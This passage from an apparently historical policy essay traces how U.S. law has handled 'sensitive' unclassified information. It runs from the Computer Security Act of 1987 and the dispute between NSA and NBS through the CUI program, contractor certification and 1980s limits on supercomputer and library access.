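The Computer Security Act gave NBS responsibility for standards to protect sensitive information in federal computer systems. NBS had to draw on NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judged them suitable. The secretary of commerce issued the standards and decided which ones were binding. Under NSDD-145 the director of NSA had approved all such standards, for civilian as well as military agencies.

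NSA kept its role in systems that always ran under the rules for classified information, and in systems that served intelligence, military command, weapons or similar missions, whether or not they held any secrets. The drafters exempted the first kind partly so that operators would not have to follow a second, weaker set of rules when they processed unclassified files on the same machines.

Under the Act, the Agriculture Department would have six months to list the computer that held its crop forecasts as containing sensitive information, and a year to write a security plan in proportion to the possible harm. It would send copies of the plan to NBS and NSA for comment and regularly train the clerks who used the machine. The budget office could reject the plan, but NSA could only comment on it. The department could set stricter standards than the binding ones.

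A new advisory board was to warn NBS and the Commerce Department about emerging problems. Besides the chairman, it had eight members from outside the government and four federal members, at least one of whom had to come from NSA.

The Congressional Budget Office, in an estimate that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed, expected the Act to cost NBS $4 million to $5 million a year. It expected planning and training across the whole government to cost another $20 million to $25 million in 1988 and somewhat less in later years. The estimate assumed about 10,000 security plans and continued help for NBS from NSA's computer security center. Although Congress had moved the authority to NBS, most of the expertise remained at NSA, and Socolar had warned that NBS's capability would have to grow significantly.

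### Two definitions of "sensitive"

The Act needed its own definition, and at first reading it resembles the one that Carlucci had withdrawn.

| Clause | Poindexter's policy, 1986 | Computer Security Act, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | Disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction | Loss, misuse, or unauthorized access or modification |
| Likelihood of harm | "Could adversely affect" | "Could adversely affect" |
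| Interests at risk | National security or "other Federal Government interests", with a long and open-ended list | The national interest, the conduct of federal programs, or privacy under the Privacy Act |
| Upper limit | Classified information | Information that an executive order or statute allows officials to keep secret for defense or foreign policy |
| Systems covered | Those of agencies and of contractors that handled the information electronically | Those that process information for the government to carry out a federal function |
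| Who decides | Agency heads, with NSA's guidance; the director of central intelligence for sources and methods | Each agency, for its own systems |
| Power to withhold | Not mentioned | Expressly denied |

The Act's definition covers hardly fewer interests than the 1986 one. "The national interest" could include everything on Poindexter's list, and the committee's own examples of harm included "loss of advanced technology, useful to a competitor", close to what the Pentagon feared. The committee pointed out that its definition left open the possibility that some unclassified information was not sensitive, but this was a very modest claim. Kammer's complaint about the 1986 definition would apply almost as well to this one. John Richardson of the IEEE had found both definitions too broad, and on the wording alone he was right.

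The most important change is in the list of harmful events. The Act lists "unauthorized access" instead of Poindexter's ambiguous "disclosure", and the committee explained that this meant information "accessed or modified in an unauthorized way". Publication with an agency's approval therefore no longer counts as a harm.

This matters most for the NTIS abstract on turbine alloys. Under the 1986 wording, an official could argue that selling the abstract was itself the harm to prevent. Under the Act, the sale is authorized, and the department's duty is to stop intruders from deleting or altering the file. The government's copy of the contractor's price list is still sensitive, but the Act doesn't cover the copy on the company's own computer unless that computer is doing the government's work. A published crop forecast also remains sensitive, but the label now implies only that the department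 should guard the file.

Because the definition still contains the word "misuse", it would not by itself prevent a determined official from saying that a Soviet engineer who lawfully buys an abstract and uses it to design a missile has misused it.

### Section 8

Under Section 8, the Computer Security Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Computer Security Act also does not authorize them to "limit, restrict, regulate, or control" the collection, disclosure, use or sale of information, in any medium, that is privately owned, in the public domain, or available to the public under FOIA or another law.

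The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology described the Act as "strictly neutral" on public disclosure. It did not change which documents agencies had to release or could lawfully withhold. The committee noted that federal officials had recently shown interest in restricting or monitoring LEXIS and NEXIS, and said the Act gave them no authority to do so. It also said that it defined "sensitive information" only to guide NBS in writing standards, not to create "a formal new category of information", but agencies later borrowed the definition for their own labels.

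Because of Section 8, Congress could accept a definition as broad as the one it had objected to. A broad definition would mean a great deal of secrecy if the label could lead to secrecy, but under the Act it could lead only to passwords, backups and training. The broad definition therefore meant somewhat higher costs, which agencies could limit by matching each plan to the risk. So Richardson's complaint is a weaker objection to the Act than to Poindexter's policy, even though it was equally true of both.

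Section 8, however, covers only powers that might come from the Act itself. It did not repeal export controls or the Pentagon's authority to withhold technical data, and a later president could still issue a directive based on some other authority. It also does not prevent voluntary caution. If the *Omni* account is correct, Mead dropped the NTIS database without any legal order. Congress also left out the public notice that Socolar had suggested, so an agency could label a system sensitive without telling its users, and Congress would have to rely on the budget office to notice if agencies applied the label too widely.

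The Act's standards concerned how agencies secured their computers, and the committee had tried hard to keep the question of public access out of the law. Some readers misunderstood this from the beginning. In February 1988 Agres described the Act as giving a civilian agency the authority to set standards "on access to unclassified data". Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association told Agres that the law did not address all of his members' concerns but was "a tremendous step forward".

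### The Office of Technology Assessment's advice

*Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* appeared in October 1987, between the House and Senate votes. Brooks's committee was one of the two that had requested it, and the advisory panel included both Jerry Berman of the ACLU and a senior scientist from NSA. The Office of Technology Assessment compared three arrangements for protecting unclassified electronic information:

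- **Centralize the work in NSA.** One agency would develop safeguards for all government systems.
- **Keep the existing arrangement.** NSA would lead in practice, with support from NBS.
- **Separate the two agencies.** NSA would serve defense needs and NBS civilian ones, as H.R. 145 proposed.

The office concluded that the first two options would do least to reduce tension or to keep intelligence work apart from civilian matters. Separation might make American codebreaking harder if businesses developed strong codes without NSA's involvement and those codes spread abroad. No option served every national interest. The office recommended a process for weighing the competing interests, and thought they would be difficult to weigh if the Defense Department, and NSA in particular, made the policy alone.

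On this analysis, the Act's main weakness was that it did not provide for unclassified research on new safeguards. The office thought such research would help companies protect themselves without depending on the government, perhaps more than anything else would. The omission was serious because an agency that has to write standards without doing much research of its own will tend to rely on whoever has done it.

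The government had tried dividing the work before. In 1977 President Carter's directive PD-24 made the Defense Department responsible for sensitive communications related to national security and gave the Commerce Department a limited role in teaching other agencies about interception. Commerce ran seminars for more than 1,500 federal employees. But the directive did not define "sensitive information" or information "useful to a foreign adversary", so department heads had little guidance on what to protect. The two departments also failed to agree on a national policy for cryptography. In 1982 budget cuts ended Commerce's part of the program.

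The office saw a connection between this failure and the one in 1986. Carter's officials had given agencies too little definition to work with, and Poindexter's had given them a definition so broad that the public would not accept it. The Act avoided both problems by keeping a broad definition and limiting its consequences. It did not solve the funding problem that had ended the earlier civilian program.

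### NSA's influence on civilian standards

Carlucci's withdrawal of the Poindexter policy left NSA's role intact. In November 1987, while the Computer Security Act was still before the Senate, Agres's *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* reported that NSA was still setting policy and that the administration had not revised NSDD-145, the directive that gave the agency the lead. The House committee intended the Act to cancel the directive's authority over unclassified systems, but Reagan never amended the directive.

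In 1989 NSA and NBS, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a joint technical working group. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, regards the memorandum as an attempt to return to NSA the authority that Congress had given to NIST. On its page about the Act, EPIC attributes two disputed products to the working group: the Digital Signature Standard, a method of proving who signed an electronic document, and the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption device whose keys the government would hold so that officials with legal authority could listen in.

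EPIC campaigned against both, and its charge is hard to judge from the arrangement alone. The Act told NIST to draw on NSA's work and coordinate closely with it, so a joint working group is roughly what Congress had ordered. But the Act also clearly gave NIST the final decision. NIST had a few million dollars a year for the work, while NSA had most of the country's expertise in codes, so NIST could comply fully with the law and still rarely disagree with NSA. If that happened, the Act's weak point was the shortage of independent research that the Office of Technology Assessment had identified, more than anything in the memorandum.

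An internal NSA memorandum that EPIC obtained under FOIA supports suspicions about the agency's earlier conduct. In it, Clinton Brooks, an assistant to NSA's director, wrote that in 1984 the agency had "engineered" NSDD-145 through the Reagan administration and so taken responsibility for information security away from NBS. This is one official's summary, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate in an internal document. The memorandum casts doubt on Latham's assurance to Congress that cabinet-level civilians ran the system, since NSA may have designed it.

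The dispute continued into the 1990s. EPIC reports that in 1994 President Clinton created a Security Policy Board, which recommended putting all government computer security work under NSA. This was the first of the three arrangements the Office of Technology Assessment had compared, and the office had advised against it.

### NSD-42 replaces NSDD-145

President George H. W. Bush formally settled the question in July 1990 by signing National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), which rescinded NSDD-145 except for some telecommunications work already under way. The new directive covered only "national security systems", meaning systems run by the government, its contractors or its agents that hold classified information or serve the intelligence and military missions exempted from the Computer Security Act. It gave no authority over the security of any other system, and surviving older programs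 could not apply to systems under the Act.

Bush kept most of the old organization. An assistant secretary of defense still chaired the interagency committee, the secretary of defense remained the executive agent, and the director of NSA remained the national manager and approved all standards for the systems covered. A committee chaired by the Defense Department replaced Reagan's steering group of cabinet members in the oversight role, so the military's position inside the structure, if anything, became stronger. But the structure now governed far fewer computers, and NSA had to coordinate with NIST under the Act.

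The part of the directive that the government has released does not contain the phrase "sensitive, but unclassified." It also lacks the instruction to identify sensitive private information and recommend steps to protect it, which had worried the database companies in 1984. Which agency sets a computer's security standards now depends on what the computer is for or whether it holds secrets. NSA sets them for a flight computer built into a fighter, even if nothing in it is classified, while NIST sets them for the computers that hold the Agriculture Department's crop forecasts.

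## Whether a middle category stays narrow: the record since 1988

The Computer Security Act put a broad definition of "sensitive" information into federal law, along with a clause denying that the Act gave anyone new power to withhold information. Over the next twenty years agencies used the word heavily and paid much less attention to the clause. Opponents of the 1986 policy had predicted that a loosely defined category would spread, and until about 2010 they were mostly right. The government has since redesigned the category as controlled unclassified information (CUI), and it is harder to tell whether that version stays within its limits.

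### Borrowed definitions

Nobody wrote a government-wide definition to replace Poindexter's. Agencies that wanted a "sensitive" label defined it using existing laws. In December 2006 the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* reported that some agencies relied on the Computer Security Act's wording and on the kinds of records covered by FOIA's exemptions or the Privacy Act.

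Neither the 1987 definition nor FOIA's exemptions worked well for marking documents. An agency that copied the definition into a manual on handling documents turned a rule about securing computers into one about what to keep from the public, and left out Section 8, which had made the definition harmless. FOIA's exemptions work badly as labels because officials apply them when somebody requests a record, and can often release an exempt record if they see no harm. An employee who marks a document when she writes it has to decide without knowing who will ask for it.

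Some agencies claimed that SBU information was exempt from FOIA, although the label alone gave no exemption. Requesters could expect to win on that point if they sued, but they got nothing if they accepted the refusal.

In 2002 Congress replaced the 1987 approach with the Federal Information Security Management Act, which focused more purely on protecting systems. Under it, agencies rate all their information by how much its confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. The Congressional Research Service thought the act made the old definition of "sensitive" moot. Agencies kept using their labels anyway, which suggests that the labels served some purpose other than computer security.

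### After September 2001

A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department told agencies that it would defend them if they had a "sound legal basis" for withholding a record, reversing the Clinton administration's presumption of disclosure. On 19 March 2002 Andrew Card, President George W. Bush's chief of staff, ordered agencies to review how they protected information about weapons of mass destruction and anything else that terrorists might misuse, and to report within ninety days.

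Officials at the Justice Department and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that oversees classification, wrote the guidance that went with Card's memorandum. In a separate passage on "sensitive but unclassified" information related to homeland security, they asked agencies to weigh the need for protection against the benefits of open scientific exchange in each case. They did not define the term, but they suggested FOIA exemptions that might apply, including one for internal personnel rules that some courts had extended to material that could help a person break the law. In 2011 the Supreme Court limited that exemption to personnel matters in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. Agencies could still mark such material as sensitive, but they had lost one of their main legal grounds for withholding it.

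Congress also widened the category. In the Homeland Security Act of 2002, it told the President to set procedures for protecting and sharing "sensitive but unclassified" homeland security information, again without defining the term. It also exempted information about critical infrastructure from FOIA if companies submitted it voluntarily. The label "sensitive security information", which began with air travel in the 1970s, came to cover other kinds of transportation. By 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service, there were also legal restrictions on some biological, geospatial, environmental and nuclear information.

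These laws weaken the simplest version of the critics' prediction, that officials would stretch a vague label on their own. Part of the growth came from legislators who decided, after an attack, that certain subjects needed control. Berman of the ACLU had asked for that procedure in 1987. However, the most open-ended label, SBU itself, grew through a memorandum rather than a law.

Over the same two years, Bush gave original classification power to the secretaries of agriculture and of health and human services, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and the director of his science office. Agencies therefore gained more freedom both to classify information and to label it, and a heightened fear of terrorism could have increased both practices. This makes the period a poor test of the 1980s argument over whether a middle category replaces secrecy or openness.

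The arguments for control were familiar. The Congressional Research Service quoted one estimate that adversaries got up to 80 percent of their intelligence from open sources, and another that put the figure at 90 percent for information about targets such as dams and nuclear sites. Some people also argued that terrorists could combine harmless pieces of information into something dangerous. Both percentages, like the Pentagon's 1985 figure for Soviet collecting, measure how much information comes from open sources, which is a poor guide to how much of the harm does.

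### Counting the labels

In March 2006 GAO published a survey in which 26 agencies reported 56 different designations for sensitive unclassified information, 16 of them from a single agency. GAO found no government-wide policy on when to apply most of these designations, and more than half of the agencies said they had trouble sharing the information. A year later Thomas McNamara, who ran the government's program for sharing information on terrorism, told Congress that about 20 departments and agencies used more than 100 markings and more than 130 sets of labeling or handling procedures.

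The rise from 56 to more than 100 in a year probably reflects different ways of counting. Nobody made a similar count in 1988, so it is unclear how much the number has grown since then. But the Congressional Research Service found that more agencies began using the term, or a variant of it, after 2001.

The number of labels is also a better measure of confusion than of restriction, since fifty labels might apply to a few hundred documents and one label to millions. In another audit that month, GAO found that the Energy and Defense departments did not require employees to have training before they marked documents. The departments also did not check afterward whether the markings were correct, so neither could say how often its employees marked documents incorrectly.

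On 16 December 2005 Bush had told agencies to standardize how they designated, marked and handled SBU information. He was responding mainly to officials who could not get information from one another, such as police who needed warnings from federal agencies. An office that received a document with an unfamiliar stamp did not know who was allowed to see it, so the safest course was to show it to nobody. Librarians had made much the same complaint in 1987, but it carried more weight coming from people trying to catch terrorists.

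In May 2008 Bush adopted the term "controlled unclassified information" for material related to terrorism. President Obama extended the idea to the whole executive branch in Executive Order 13556, signed on 4 November 2010, and made the National Archives responsible for it, through ISOO. ISOO's detailed rule came out in September 2016, almost eleven years after Bush's 2005 instruction.

### How CUI works

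The 2016 rule defines CUI by legal authority. In the wording quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Last Call* (2026), CUI is information the government holds, or someone else holds on its behalf, "that a law, regulation, or Governmentwide policy requires or permits" an agency to protect or to share only in limited ways. An employee therefore has to identify which authority covers the information, whereas officials under Poindexter's policy had to judge whether disclosure could do harm.

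Suppose an engineer at NASA finishes a report on a turbine blade that falls under the export regulations. She looks in the CUI Registry, a public ISOO website with more than a hundred categories in about twenty groups, and finds the category for export-controlled information, with the laws and regulations behind it. If those authorities set specific handling rules, the information is "CUI Specified" and she follows them. If not, it is "CUI Basic" and the standard rules apply. She puts the CUI banner on each page, names her agency, and adds a limit on distribution if an authority supports one. Colleagues can read the report if that serves a lawful government purpose, a looser test than a security clearance. Under Obama's order, she should not mark the information if she has significant doubt about whether it qualifies.

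Marking a document as CUI has no effect on a FOIA request. The agency still needs an exemption that fits the contents, and the rule bars agencies from citing FOIA as the authority for calling something CUI. This prevents the circular reasoning agencies used after 1988, when they defined a label by FOIA's exemptions and then invoked that label as if it were an exemption.

The three ordinary items from 1986 come out better under this scheme:

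- An unpublished crop forecast could qualify, since a federal statute makes it a crime for officials to leak crop information early. Under current instructions the agency has to name a date or event that ends the control, and here the event is publication. A published forecast is not CUI, although it remained "sensitive" under both the 1986 policy and the 1987 Act.
- The abstract on turbine alloys that NTIS already sells does not qualify, because no law restricts it. An official who believes in the mosaic argument can't use it to mark the abstract.
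- The contractor's price list qualifies in the government's files, where the law protects trade secrets. The company's own copy does not, because the company isn't holding it for the government.

The scheme is looser than it appears because a "Governmentwide policy" is enough to support a category, and the executive branch can write one without Congress. Poindexter's 1986 directive was a policy for the whole executive branch, so if a White House issued something like it today, ISOO could arguably list it as the authority for a new category. The public would at least see the entry, whereas the 1986 directive never appeared in the Federal Register.

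The other gap is in who may apply the label. In fiscal 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 officials with original classification authority, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The CUI rule has no comparable list, and ordinary employees mark documents in the course of their work. In 2006 the Congressional Research Service said Congress would likely discuss limiting how many people could designate information as SBU, but the CUI program relies on training instead.

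### Adoption since 2016

Since the rule took effect, slow adoption has been a more visible problem than growth. ISOO tracks 15 cabinet departments and 67 other agencies, and its figures for the end of fiscal 2024 are self-reported by the agencies.

| Requirement | ISOO's deadline | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency CUI policy | 31 December 2020 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
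| Physical safeguards | 31 December 2021 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Computer safeguards | 31 December 2021 | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The recommendations that Bush ordered in 2005 were to go to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office expected to finish its own CUI policy at the end of 2029. The Interior Department expected to have its physical safeguards in place in September 2031. The National Archives, which runs the program, had not finished its policy either. ISOO conceded that CUI had "not yet resolved" the old problems of inconsistent marking and needlessly restrictive rules on sharing.

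Some of the delay came from doubt about whether the program would survive. In June 2022 the National Security Council staff began a review of whether to revise or replace Obama's order, and many agencies slowed or stopped work while they waited. The review produced no new policy. On 2 September 2026 ISOO withdrew its notice about the review and confirmed that the 2010 order and the 2016 rule still govern (ISOO 2026). Agencies must train their staff, inspect their own programs every year, and give people who hold CUI a way to challenge a marking. In the same notice ISOO canceled the 2020 deadlines that half the agencies had missed, and set no new ones. In a companion notice it reminded agencies that waivers exist only for a few narrow purposes (ISOO, summary of the two notices, 2026).

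Another change in 2026 points toward secrecy. ISOO (2026) announced in June that it would issue guidance on classified information and CUI in a single series, because the government must treat both "as having national security implications". Many CUI categories, such as tax and personal records, have little to do with national security. Merging the series does not restrict anyone's access to information, but the Computer Security Act had separated the two kinds of information, and officials who see them as variants of the same thing may come to handle them alike.

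#### The acquisition rule

CUI binds agencies directly, but it reaches most companies only through contracts. The councils that write federal purchasing rules opened a case on CUI in 2017 and published a proposal in January 2025 (Federal Register 2025). Their revised proposal, published on 23 June 2026, would hold civilian contractors, including sellers of many commercial services, to roughly the security rules that have applied to defense contractors since 2017. Comments closed on 23 July, and the councils gave no date for a final rule.

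Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) describes two provisions with opposite effects on how much information is controlled. For each contract, the agency would have to fill in a standard form identifying the CUI involved, so a company would know from the start what it had to protect. Latham's committee never offered the database companies anything so definite. But a contractor who believed that something was CUI with a missing or wrong mark would have to tell the agency within 72 hours and treat the material as CUI until an official decided. A government employee who doubts whether to mark a document, by contrast, must leave it unmarked. EDUCAUSE, a university information technology association, asked the councils for objective indicators of what counts as "clear evidence" that a mark is missing. Without them, a cautious company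 will err toward control, as authors did before the SPIE meeting of 1982.

#### Contractor certification

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, also wanted proof that its contractors complied. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC), companies that handle CUI began assessing themselves in November 2025, and outside assessors were to start checking them on 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the outside assessments, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need for more suppliers. The security rules and the self-assessments remain in force.

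MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department had cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for each certification of a small business that needed an outside assessor, and about $388,600 where a self-assessment was enough. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that he had a quote of just under $200,000. Even the lower figure is hard on a firm that size. The 1987 Act had let each agency match its security costs to the risk. When contractors have to pay for a fixed set of 110 safeguards, a broad label can drive a small company out of the market even if it doesn't restrict who can read the information.

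The expense may also limit use of the label, because it gives contractors a reason to complain about loose marking. Davies received more than 1,100 responses to her department's request for comments, and SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department was considering industry's concerns about inconsistent CUI marking. In late October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

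### CUI on campus

On paper CUI and fundamental research hardly overlap, because NSDD-189 still bars agencies from restricting unclassified results without a statute.

Problems usually arise from the information a sponsor supplies. Suppose the Air Force pays a professor to study how cracks spread in metal and sends her a controlled drawing of an engine part. The drawing is controlled unclassified information (CUI), but her general findings about cracks contain nothing from it. The Pentagon's standard contract clause on disclosure requires approval before a contractor releases unclassified information about the work. It exempts fundamental research only if the contracting officer has certified the project in writing and the project involves no controlled defense information. Because she has the drawing, she may need permission to publish her findings. If she notices the problem before she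 signs, she can avoid it by asking the Air Force to keep the drawing or by splitting the work into two contracts.

Agencies were writing restrictions into research awards well before CUI. In April 2004 the Association of American Universities and a partner organization listed 138 cases in which agencies had demanded limits on publication or foreign participation, and called for a return to NSDD-189. The practice was common enough to worry them, but the share of research affected can't be calculated from this figure because the Congressional Research Service reported it without saying how many awards the universities had examined.

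In at least one case, universities limited the expansion of a control. In 2004 and 2005 the inspectors general of the Commerce and Defense departments proposed a strict reading of the export rules. This reading could have required an export license to train certain foreign researchers to use ordinary laboratory equipment, such as a fermenter, even if the research was fundamental. Commerce then proposed to judge nationality by country of birth, and Defense proposed badges and separate work areas. After universities and the presidents of the National Academies objected, Commerce dropped the birthplace test in January 2006, and Defense withdrew its badge proposal in August. Both departments had published their proposals for comment, which Poindexter had not done.

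The present burden on universities mostly concerns computer systems. Cummings (2026) wrote in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that the certification deadline had also covered universities, and that the association wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts. A university that takes a few CUI projects has to build a secure system for them, and may decide to turn such work away. In that case, the label keeps its researchers from the information even though no one has denied them access.

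### Two readings of the same record

A critic can argue that the category has proved unlimited. After Congress rejected the 1986 definition, officials revived it piecemeal under dozens of labels, and the government eventually responded by adopting most of what those labels covered as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The CUI registry runs from nuclear materials to archaeological sites. Ordinary employees can apply the mark, and contractors may soon have to treat material as CUI if they suspect it qualifies. In a 2025 report, the Pentagon's inspector general's office blacked out passages because the department had identified them as CUI "not releasable to the public". The department would still need an exemption to refuse a FOIA request for those passages, but readers of the published report see only a labeled black box in their place.

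A defender can answer that the early growth happened because nobody had tied the label to law. Since 2010 every category has needed an authority, which anyone can look up, and holders of a document can challenge its marking. The order and the rule have survived three changes of president and a formal attempt to reconsider them. On this view the registry's breadth is not a problem, because Congress or an agency had already protected tax returns and trade secrets before CUI existed.

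The program's defenders are largely right about its list of categories, which is public and has a legal basis. But a fixed list does not prevent an employee from applying a category to the wrong document, so critics are also largely right about what happens to documents. The defenders' case is also weaker at agencies that have not finished adopting the program, where old habits may continue.

Reviewing a sample of marked documents would do much to show whether CUI has stayed narrow. ISOO already does this for classified documents. In fiscal 2024 it examined 161 at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent, most often a missing list of sources. Its annual report has no equivalent figure for CUI. A reviewer could draw 1,000 documents marked as CUI and check whether the authority cited for each covers its contents. If 50 failed, the link to law would be limiting use of the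 marking, but if 400 failed, the registry would be doing little to restrain the people who apply it. It would also help to know how often agencies release marked pages in full in response to FOIA requests, how many challenges succeed, and how many categories ISOO has added based on policy alone. Agencies must already report annually to ISOO on their programs, so some of these numbers should be available.

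The audits so far have looked mainly at management. *OIG Audit Report No 24 AUD 05* (NARA OIG, 2024), an outside auditor's review for the National Archives, covered ISOO's oversight of classified information and CUI from January 2021 to June 2023 and made six recommendations for improving it. In June 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's components had not ensured that CUI documents and emails carried the required markings. That finding concerns missing markings more than unnecessary ones, and an office can easily make both errors.

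The most direct evidence of overmarking comes from contractors, who have a financial interest in a narrower label but know what the government sends them. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported that witnesses at the November 2026 hearing said unclear markings led companies to secure entire packages of data when only a small part needed protection. Lattie testified that the department's own task force had concluded that clearer marking had "the greatest potential" to reduce the number of companies facing the costs. If he summarized it correctly, officials with no reason to exaggerate the problem agree that the label covers too much, though no witness gave a rate of overmarking.

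Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining company in Georgia, described a problem that better marking may not solve. Her firm sends parts out for specialized work such as heat treatment, and the government tells it to share only the information each supplier needs. But an engineering drawing "can't be neatly separated or redacted", she said, without losing details the supplier needs. One controlled dimension can therefore make the whole drawing CUI, even if everyone has followed the rule, and an audit that counted only wrongly marked documents would miss the problem.

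## Whether access to unclassified material can be restricted in practice

Marking a document correctly protects it only if someone can tell which readers to admit. Supporters of a middle category assumed that the government could admit Americans and allies and keep out Soviet collectors without harming the research it wanted to protect. Librarians and database companies doubted this, mainly because they expected to have to check readers themselves.

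Three attempts to restrict access to unclassified material give some evidence of whether such restrictions work in practice. In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to keep Soviet-bloc scholars off university supercomputers. Around the same time, the FBI asked librarians to watch their readers. In December 2011 the American government asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on bird flu.

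### University supercomputers

A supercomputer should be easier to guard than a report, because nobody can photocopy it and its operators know who is using it. Supercomputers were also rare. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified minutes and papers, counted 109 American-made machines worldwide outside the Defense Department. Of the 65 in the United States, government agencies had 29, private owners 30 and universities 6.

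Early in 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $200 million for new supercomputer centers at four universities. The NSF knew that the White House and several departments were working on a policy about foreign users, but it set its own limit without waiting for them. Its contracts required the universities to bar citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China from using the machines.

University officials refused to sign, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. NSF then asked them only to promise to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego agreed, as did the consortium that ran the Princeton center, though the consortium reserved the right to withdraw. Illinois and Cornell rejected even the promise, and NSF dropped it for them. NSF's only authority over users came from its funding. Arthur Kusinski,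 one of its lawyers, said that if a university paid for its own machine, there was "not a whole lot that Washington can do" except refuse or limit visas.

One reason for the rule was an arrangement with Japan that the administration could not fully explain to the universities. William Schneider, the under secretary of state who led the interagency work, noted in August 1985 that the arrangement's existence was classified. In 1984 the administration had persuaded Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers, to sell them abroad only if the buyer kept out citizens of the countries under the Western embargo. Japan had since refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds. The United States had no matching rule, but its negotiators had told the Japanese that they planned one.

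Officials feared that visitors would use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons or hunt submarines. Scientists from embargoed countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours, which some officials thought was enough for serious military work. The State Department papers do not describe anyone who had done such work. At the meeting on 12 August, the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, and the White House science office said the facts for restricting access were "not well developed." Neither had yet been briefed on the threat, and NSA offered to brief them.

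Schneider's group considered three ways to check users. The government could refuse visas or write limits into them, which would spare the universities but require the FBI and the immigration service to track the people admitted. It could make exceptions case by case. Or each center's managers could screen the programs that embargoed scientists wanted to run, which the group expected would make the managers uncomfortable. The group also thought it would be impossible to demand a complete ban abroad while allowing access at home. The committee decided to open by proposing a complete ban to the universities.

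Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* reported that Stephen Bryen of the Pentagon opposed exceptions to the restrictions because he had "serious doubts that we are capable of administering" them. He accepted that the government would have great difficulty watching everyone whose visa carried a restriction, but said that the FBI "follows them around now". The article also reported the best evidence on how many people the restrictions would affect. John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputing office, had the State Department's computers check the names of 700 principal investigators, and they found two people whom the policy might exclude, both Czech.

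Connolly called this "at most" a 1 percent problem and thought it not worth risking the program over. But his figure also weakens the universities' claim that the ban would damage American research, because excluding two people in 700 would do little direct harm. The ban would instead have made the universities less willing to take part. The American Physical Society's council accepted the government's right to classify, but said that government attempts to decide who could use unclassified academic facilities "must be resisted".

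The ban also had a large gap, because Boeing and other companies rented out supercomputer time. One Hollywood firm leased out its Cray when it was not making film graphics. A Pentagon official, Donald Goldstein, objected in *Curb on Campus Computers* to giving the Soviets access in the United States to machines that it would not sell them. He was right that this was inconsistent, but a rule for campuses alone would not have fixed it. Schneider's aide Pamela Smith said that controlling only the campus machines "just wouldn't make sense".

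#### Watching the work instead of the passport

On 27 September NSF director Erich Bloch sent Schneider another plan. The centers would lock the machines in rooms staffed day and night, issue passwords, and give most of the machine time to peer-reviewed projects. They would record each user's time to the millisecond and give NSF a list of all users, which intelligence agencies could see. Soviet-bloc students could have small amounts of time for coursework under a professor's supervision.

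Suppose a Polish astronomer is granted ten hours of computer time to model a comet. The visa rule would deny her that time, while Bloch's plan would let her use it and have someone question her if she used thirty hours or produced no comet model. The plan would not stop a clever visitor from hiding a small military calculation inside a legitimate one. It still seems reasonable because, according to Schneider's own paper, his group broadly agreed that visitors were unlikely to run military work if they expected somebody to monitor them.

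Monitoring was tolerable here partly because researchers already had to tell the center what they wanted to compute. But Bloch's group found it impracticable to physically secure every remote terminal, as the government had proposed, because there were so many. NSF suggested securing the computers that the terminals connected to instead. That would keep out people without a password, but it could not identify someone using a borrowed password at a remote terminal.

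How the dispute ended is unclear. In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another* said that the government had "apparently won". Two years later The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Coalition Building Pays Off* reported that NSF had drafted guidelines that would let foreign scientists use American supercomputers, and had submitted them to the administration. Neither article mentions a university center turning a scholar away. In Britain, which had a new regulation for American-made machines, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would ban all contact between academics who used them and colleagues in 19 embargoed countries. The minister answered "No" (Hansard, 1986).

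### The FBI in the library

Libraries had none of the records that made Bloch's plan possible. Readers did not have to explain why they wanted a journal, and libraries recorded loans so that they could get the journals back. The FBI nevertheless wanted librarians to notice suspicious readers. It had been interested in libraries since 1962. It concentrated on the New York area after August 1986, when it arrested Gennadiy Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations who had recruited a student to collect technical information from university libraries.

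The FBI based its case on theft as well as reading. *At the U.N. Library — Nothing Changes* (Huber, 1988), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, quoted the FBI's January 1988 report that Soviet officers and their agents had stolen "hundreds of thousands" of microfiche from specialized libraries to avoid copying them. If that is true, the libraries had suffered a serious loss. But stealing microfiche was already a crime, and libraries could guard the microfiche without asking readers where they were born.

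Huber also gave a reason to doubt that monitoring library users would keep the material from Moscow. Soviet citizens had directed the United Nations library in New York since 1964, and through it they could borrow from American libraries and search some American databases. A Soviet collector turned away by a Columbia librarian could ask colleagues at the United Nations for the same report.

#### What the agents asked for

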